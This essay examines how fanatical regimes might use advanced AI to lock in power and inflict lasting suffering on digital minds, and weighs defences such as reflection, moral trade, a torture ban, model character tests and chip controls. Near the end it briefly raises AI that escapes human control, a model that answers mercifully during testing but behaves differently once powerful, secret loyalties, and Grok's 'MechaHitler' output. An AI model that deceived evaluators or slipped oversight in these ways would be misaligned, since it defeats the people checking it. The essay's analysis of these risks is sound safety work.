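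None of this would have to be ready on the first day. A government that secured itself for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last real chance to remove a regime could therefore come well before it looks permanent.

*AGI and Lock-in* covers what would be feasible and says little about what is likely. It expresses particular confidence that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, partly because the society could give up economic growth and new technology to do so. It gives a probability of 20% or more that stability for trillions of years is feasible. The paper assumes that somebody learns how to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, and it expresses less confidence in that step than in the others. It also assumes that a large majority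 of the world's economic and military power supports the regime. The bloc in the example has 1%, so it would need some other protection against its neighbours.

### A small bloc among stronger powers

Fanatics start from a weak position. Althaus and his co-authors counted only three authoritarian states with clearly fanatical governments (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together had about 0.5% of the world's GDP, compared with about 75% for liberal democracies. Fanatics also make bad allies, because they tend to see other fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt. They reason badly too. The Nazi nuclear programme, for example, failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". These handicaps add up over time, so fanatics' prospects worsen the longer AGI takes to arrive.

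Althaus and his co-authors accept that fanatics will probably lose, but they see two ways fanatics could overcome their handicaps. A regime can allow clear thinking in the few areas where it needs results, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, or it can steal what others have invented. A commenter on the fanaticism essay suggested that whoever runs the company that wins the AI race could end up ruling by default, in which case a fanatic would not need the backing of a powerful state.

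Fanatics could also impose permanent punishment without controlling the whole world. The world has nearly always had several independent powers, and in January 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74% chance that it still would after transformative AI. A small bloc could survive among stronger ones if territory were much easier to defend than to attack. Forethought thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely.

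Outsiders might also leave the bloc alone. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and there is a strong norm against interfering in other countries. Althaus and his co-authors add that people who doubt that digital minds can suffer would have little reason to fight a war for them.

The claim that star systems would be so easy to defend is a guess. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers invented ways past them. Forethought also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the others, because rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If that happened before the bloc had settled anywhere defensible, the bloc would survive only as long as the leading power tolerated it.

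### Are fanatics the right people to worry about?

Much of the case for worrying about fanatics is historical. Althaus and his co-authors count ideological fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. Together, the ten killed about 181 million people, 68% of the deaths in all atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000.

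The count depends on several judgement calls. Althaus and his co-authors, who say they are not historians, split the Second World War into three entries. They left out famines they considered unintended, including those in British India and the one Mao's Great Leap Forward caused. They started in 1800, which excludes the Mongol conquests and most of the slave trade. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven.

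Even so, fanatics have almost certainly done much of the killing. The bigger problem is that the list counts deaths. Someone who wants his enemies to suffer forever has to keep them alive, and most of the people on this list wanted their enemies dead or defeated. The count is therefore good evidence that fanatics in power do terrible harm, but weak evidence that they would keep people alive to suffer forever.

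Liberal states have also helped with mass killing. Western powers encouraged and provided intelligence for the anti-communist purges in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. One of the essay's authors responded to this objection by saying that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame, and that liberal principles give people grounds to condemn what happened.

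The first part of that reply is too convenient, because if every crime of a liberal state counts as fanaticism, no crime can count against liberalism. Communists defend communism in the same way. The author argues more convincingly that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and that the country later released the documents. But the documents came out long after the victims were dead, and a locked-in regime might never release any.

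In a comment on the fanaticism essay, one reader argued that conquerors are the greater danger. The Mongols did not think their enemies were evil, and they tolerated other religions, but they wanted an empire and had the military power to take one. On this view, atrocities come from imbalances of power, and ideology is often incidental. A co-author replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would be open to a bargain. This reply is convincing about endless punishment but less convincing about suffering in general, because a conqueror could force billions of digital minds to work in misery without hating any of them.

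The reader wanted to spread power more evenly, since even a kind ruler's values can change. The author replied that destructive wars are more likely between equals, citing the relative peace of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015. One 25-year period is too little evidence to settle that question. Neither arrangement rules out a hell. A single dominant power could shut down any hell that others built, unless a fanatic controlled it and used it to build his own. Dividing power makes a worldwide hell much less likely, but if territory is easy to defend, a small group of fanatics could build a hell on theirs and nobody could stop them.

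## Would reflection, alignment or law prevent it?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Whether its success would rule out a digital hell depends on whose goals the AI pursues. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes three possible targets: what the user wants now, what the user would want after learning and reflecting more, and a fixed set of principles that does not depend on the user.

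Intent alignment, the first target, offers no protection when a fanatic is in charge, because a better-aligned AI would only make fewer mistakes in carrying out the punishment he wants.

### What would a fanatic want after reflection?

The second target looks more promising, because people often want things by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this would not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to treat all of humanity as that friend would treat Fred. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed.

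In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky concludes that an AI would not be helping Fred by killing Steve for him. This conclusion holds only because Fred is ashamed of his hatred. If he were proud of it and wished he could hate God's enemies more, the same procedure could make him more murderous.

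Althaus and his co-authors think many fanatics wish to be more devout and zealous, and do not particularly want to be better informed. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing dissidents. If he learned the truth, he would discover that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They suggest that an AI acting in his interests might keep the truth from him and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

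That last suggestion is weaker than the rest. An AI could work out what the man would want if he knew the truth without telling him, so his distress is no reason not to do this. It is harder to say what the AI should do if he most wants to be a crueller person.

Yudkowsky also discussed what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote the first superintelligence. He expected ordinary programmers to fail at the technical problem and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He argued that programmers good enough to solve it would be too intelligent to simply write their own commandments into the machine. If they were also afraid of making a moral mistake, he suggested, they might ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to get it right. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they could only give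 him general advice, such as not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world when working out what people would want. They would then have reason to follow that advice themselves.

Yudkowsky argues that such programmers would be clever, but he assumes their moral caution without arguing for it. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a group could have the technology without either quality, because it could steal or adapt what others had built. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, for example, gave the Soviet Union comprehensive designs for the atomic bomb, which Stalin could use without becoming any wiser. This reply seems right, because a group that copied the technology would not gain the humility that years of alignment work might teach.

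### Would knowledge remove the wish to punish?

A better defence of reflection is that extreme punitive values often rest on false beliefs. Nazis who wanted to punish Jews believed in a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist. Someone who wants to torment heretics usually believes that God has condemned them. People who gave up these beliefs would no longer see the supposed wrongdoers as guilty.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. There is also some evidence that information can change the minds of committed believers. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers.

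But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring everyone to the same values. People might agree today mainly because nobody has reflected for long. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including which arguments should count and how far to stray from their present views. Many would not want to stray at all, just as politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook.

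Surveys suggest that this reluctance is common. Althaus and his co-authors cite World Values Survey results in which over 90% of people in Pakistan and over half in Iran agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. About 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion in such a conflict. These answers show how people expect to treat unwelcome evidence, not what they would want once it convinced them. Althaus and his co-authors allow that most people might put truth first after reflection. Some fanatics might even agree to the process if told that more knowledge could only prove them right.

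Knowledge would probably reduce the number of people a fanatic considers guilty more than it would change what he wants done to them. If he learned that a conspiracy never existed, he would have no conspirators to punish. But there would still be real murderers, and no discovery about the world settles how much pain a murderer deserves. A believer who learned that hell does not exist might even decide to build one.

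### Could the rest of the world buy fanatics off?

Even if fanatics kept their values, other people might still bargain with them. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges after which both parties think the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In Forethought's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both are pleased.

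Trade works best when people want different things, or when the same resources can satisfy both sides. One group might want to fill the Milky Way with a fairly ordinary utopia, while another wants as much happiness as possible and does not care where. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Today such deals often fail because people don't trust each other, but superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody could break.

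A wish to make others suffer is hard to settle by bargaining because one side wants exactly what the other wants to prevent. A bargain is still possible if the side that wants the suffering also wants other things. Suppose a bloc plans to use one star system as a hell for heretics, and its leaders would value ten extra systems for temples just as much. Their neighbours could offer them twenty systems to drop the plan, and both sides would gain. But if the leaders regard punishing heretics as a sacred duty, no number of systems will be enough, and they may treat the offer itself as an insult.

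Compensating them also gives other people a reason to want a hell, or to pretend that they do. Althaus and his co-authors note that MacAskill has discussed a version of this problem, in which people change their own values so that they value suffering, because doing so improves their bargaining position. Others could make threats without changing their values. In Forethought's example, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over his resources. If people sometimes carry out such threats, even a small share of the universe's resources could do enormous damage, because suffering may take fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, warns that the future could then "end up worse than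 nothing".

The victims may also have no part in the bargain, because Ord's definition requires only that the people trading be satisfied. Two powers could agree on how many prisoners to torment, and both think the deal a moral improvement, without consulting the prisoners.

In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among the ten billion or so people alive, perhaps "a thousand galaxies each", and letting them trade afterwards. He thought this would turn out pretty well. Althaus and his co-authors say that he now seems more pessimistic about such proposals. With his numbers, if one person in a million wanted a hell, ten thousand people would each have a thousand galaxies to build one in.

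### A ban on inflicted suffering

Equal shares fail here because they let each owner do as they like with their share. The alternative is to decide together, with one vote each. Fanatics would probably be a minority, so the others could outvote them. But the fanatics could still trade their votes on other questions for concessions, and a rule requiring very large majorities would let small groups block good proposals as well as bad ones.

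Yudkowsky also worried about what a majority might choose. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to be kind after reflection, the rest might vote to let anyone who owned a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Selfishness would stop voters from condemning themselves to hell, but it would not protect these victims, who would not exist at the time of the vote.

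Althaus and his co-authors therefore want there to be some things that no one has the power to permit. They imagine a founding charter for the period after advanced AI, and think its most important provision might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Most retributivists could accept this, since it would still allow prison and public blame. Fanatics could still worship and condemn sinners as much as they liked. Althaus and his co-authors would also protect fanatics, for instance by forbidding others to burn their holy books gratuitously.

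A regime could evade a ban on deliberate suffering by denying that its digital prisoners are sentient, since there is no agreed test for sentience that would prove it wrong. It could also design minds that consent to their punishment, so that the suffering would count as voluntary. The ban also would not cover suffering that comes from indifference.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. The essay leaves it to future research, but suggests that bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council and the International Criminal Court could provide a foundation. Neither has closed North Korea's prison camps. To protect digital minds, inspectors would need to see what was running on computers in every territory, and somebody would need enough force to shut a hell down. If distant star systems prove easy to defend, inspections would have to start before settlers left, perhaps using AI systems that travelled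 with the settlers and could not be switched off by them.

A permanent ban would itself be a form of lock-in. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into his starting design because he thought this would amount to taking over the world. He guessed that if he chose ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He expected such rights to come later from humanity's considered wishes, and allowed for a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome in advance and switch the AI off. His caution makes sense for a long list of rights but is less persuasive for a single ban on torture, because wrongly banning torture would deprive a few people of something they wanted, while wrongly permitting it could subject others to agony for as long as the regime lasted.

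In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a much smaller rule of this kind, a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. According to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, so the ban shows that a company can forbid cruelty without first settling whether anything suffers. The ban took effect on 12 November, the same day as the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. That policy applies to people who submit inputs to the company's products, so a regime running its own models would not be covered.

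Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious objection to training models to defend their own interests. It is a weaker objection to a rule about how people behave, because such a rule need not involve teaching the model anything about itself. A ban on digital torture would protect nobody if Suleyman is right about consciousness, but it would do little harm.

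### Giving the AI a better character

An AI aligned to the third target, a fixed set of principles, could enforce such a ban itself. If its principles forbade torture, it would refuse to build a hell no matter who gave the order. Anthropic already trains Claude to follow a written constitution. But a fanatic with enough influence could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf* as the principles. The method helps only if decent people write the principles first and the fanatic cannot retrain or replace the system afterwards.

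The AI's character would matter even more if it escaped human control. Althaus and his co-authors contrast a universe of trillions of "misaligned super-Buddhas" with one of trillions of "super-Stalins". Humans would have lost power in both, but the first would contain far less suffering.

In a 2025 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor listed traits to measure in AI systems because they could lead to enormous suffering, mostly by starting or escalating conflicts. They include punitiveness (a tendency to impose large punishments on wrongdoers), spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a lack of skills that help to calm a conflict. Some willingness to punish is useful, since agreements are hard to keep if nobody minds when others break them. A good test would therefore have to distinguish a proportionate response from an excessive one, as retributivist philosophers try to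 do for people.

Althaus and his co-authors propose similar tests for fanaticism. Companies could hold back a model that did badly, regulators could require a minimum score, and customers could choose a different model. Althaus and his co-authors point out that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". A test would catch behavior that blatant, but it might miss a model that gave merciful answers during testing and behaved differently once it had power.

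They advise adding training material that shows compassion and humility, and training the model to understand why *Mein Kampf* is wrong, instead of simply removing fanatical books from the data. Such filtering works poorly, and a model that knew nothing about fanaticism would be worse at arguing people out of it.

### Keeping AI away from dangerous people

This would be less urgent if fanatics never gained control of powerful AI. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann proposed developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits, partly so that institutions could screen candidates for powerful positions. By 2026, Althaus and his new co-authors were much less hopeful. They consider most existing measures almost useless and doubt there is time to develop better ones. They also expect that AI companies and the US government would refuse to turn away strong candidates who scored badly. They think it might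 be possible to screen the people whose ratings help train AI models, because those people have less power to object.

A test for sadism or psychopathy could also miss a sincere fanatic, who may have neither trait. But he may be easier to identify, because he is often proud of his views, and the difficulty is then getting people to believe that he means them. Hitler set out his views in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and in 1906 Lenin called openly for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination".

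The remaining proposals restrict access to the technology. Controls on uranium helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and Althaus and his co-authors hope that controls on advanced chips could do something similar for AI. They also propose keeping the largest data centres out of autocracies, where a government could seize them, and protecting AI models much better against theft.

Export controls do nothing about a fanatic who already leads an AI company or the government that regulates it. To address this danger, the essay endorses proposals from researchers at Forethought. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. More people would also have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had sole access. Wider access makes a coup harder, but it also gives more people the chance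 to misuse or steal the technology. Sharing it among several accountable institutions would be safer than leaving it with one chief executive or releasing it to everyone.
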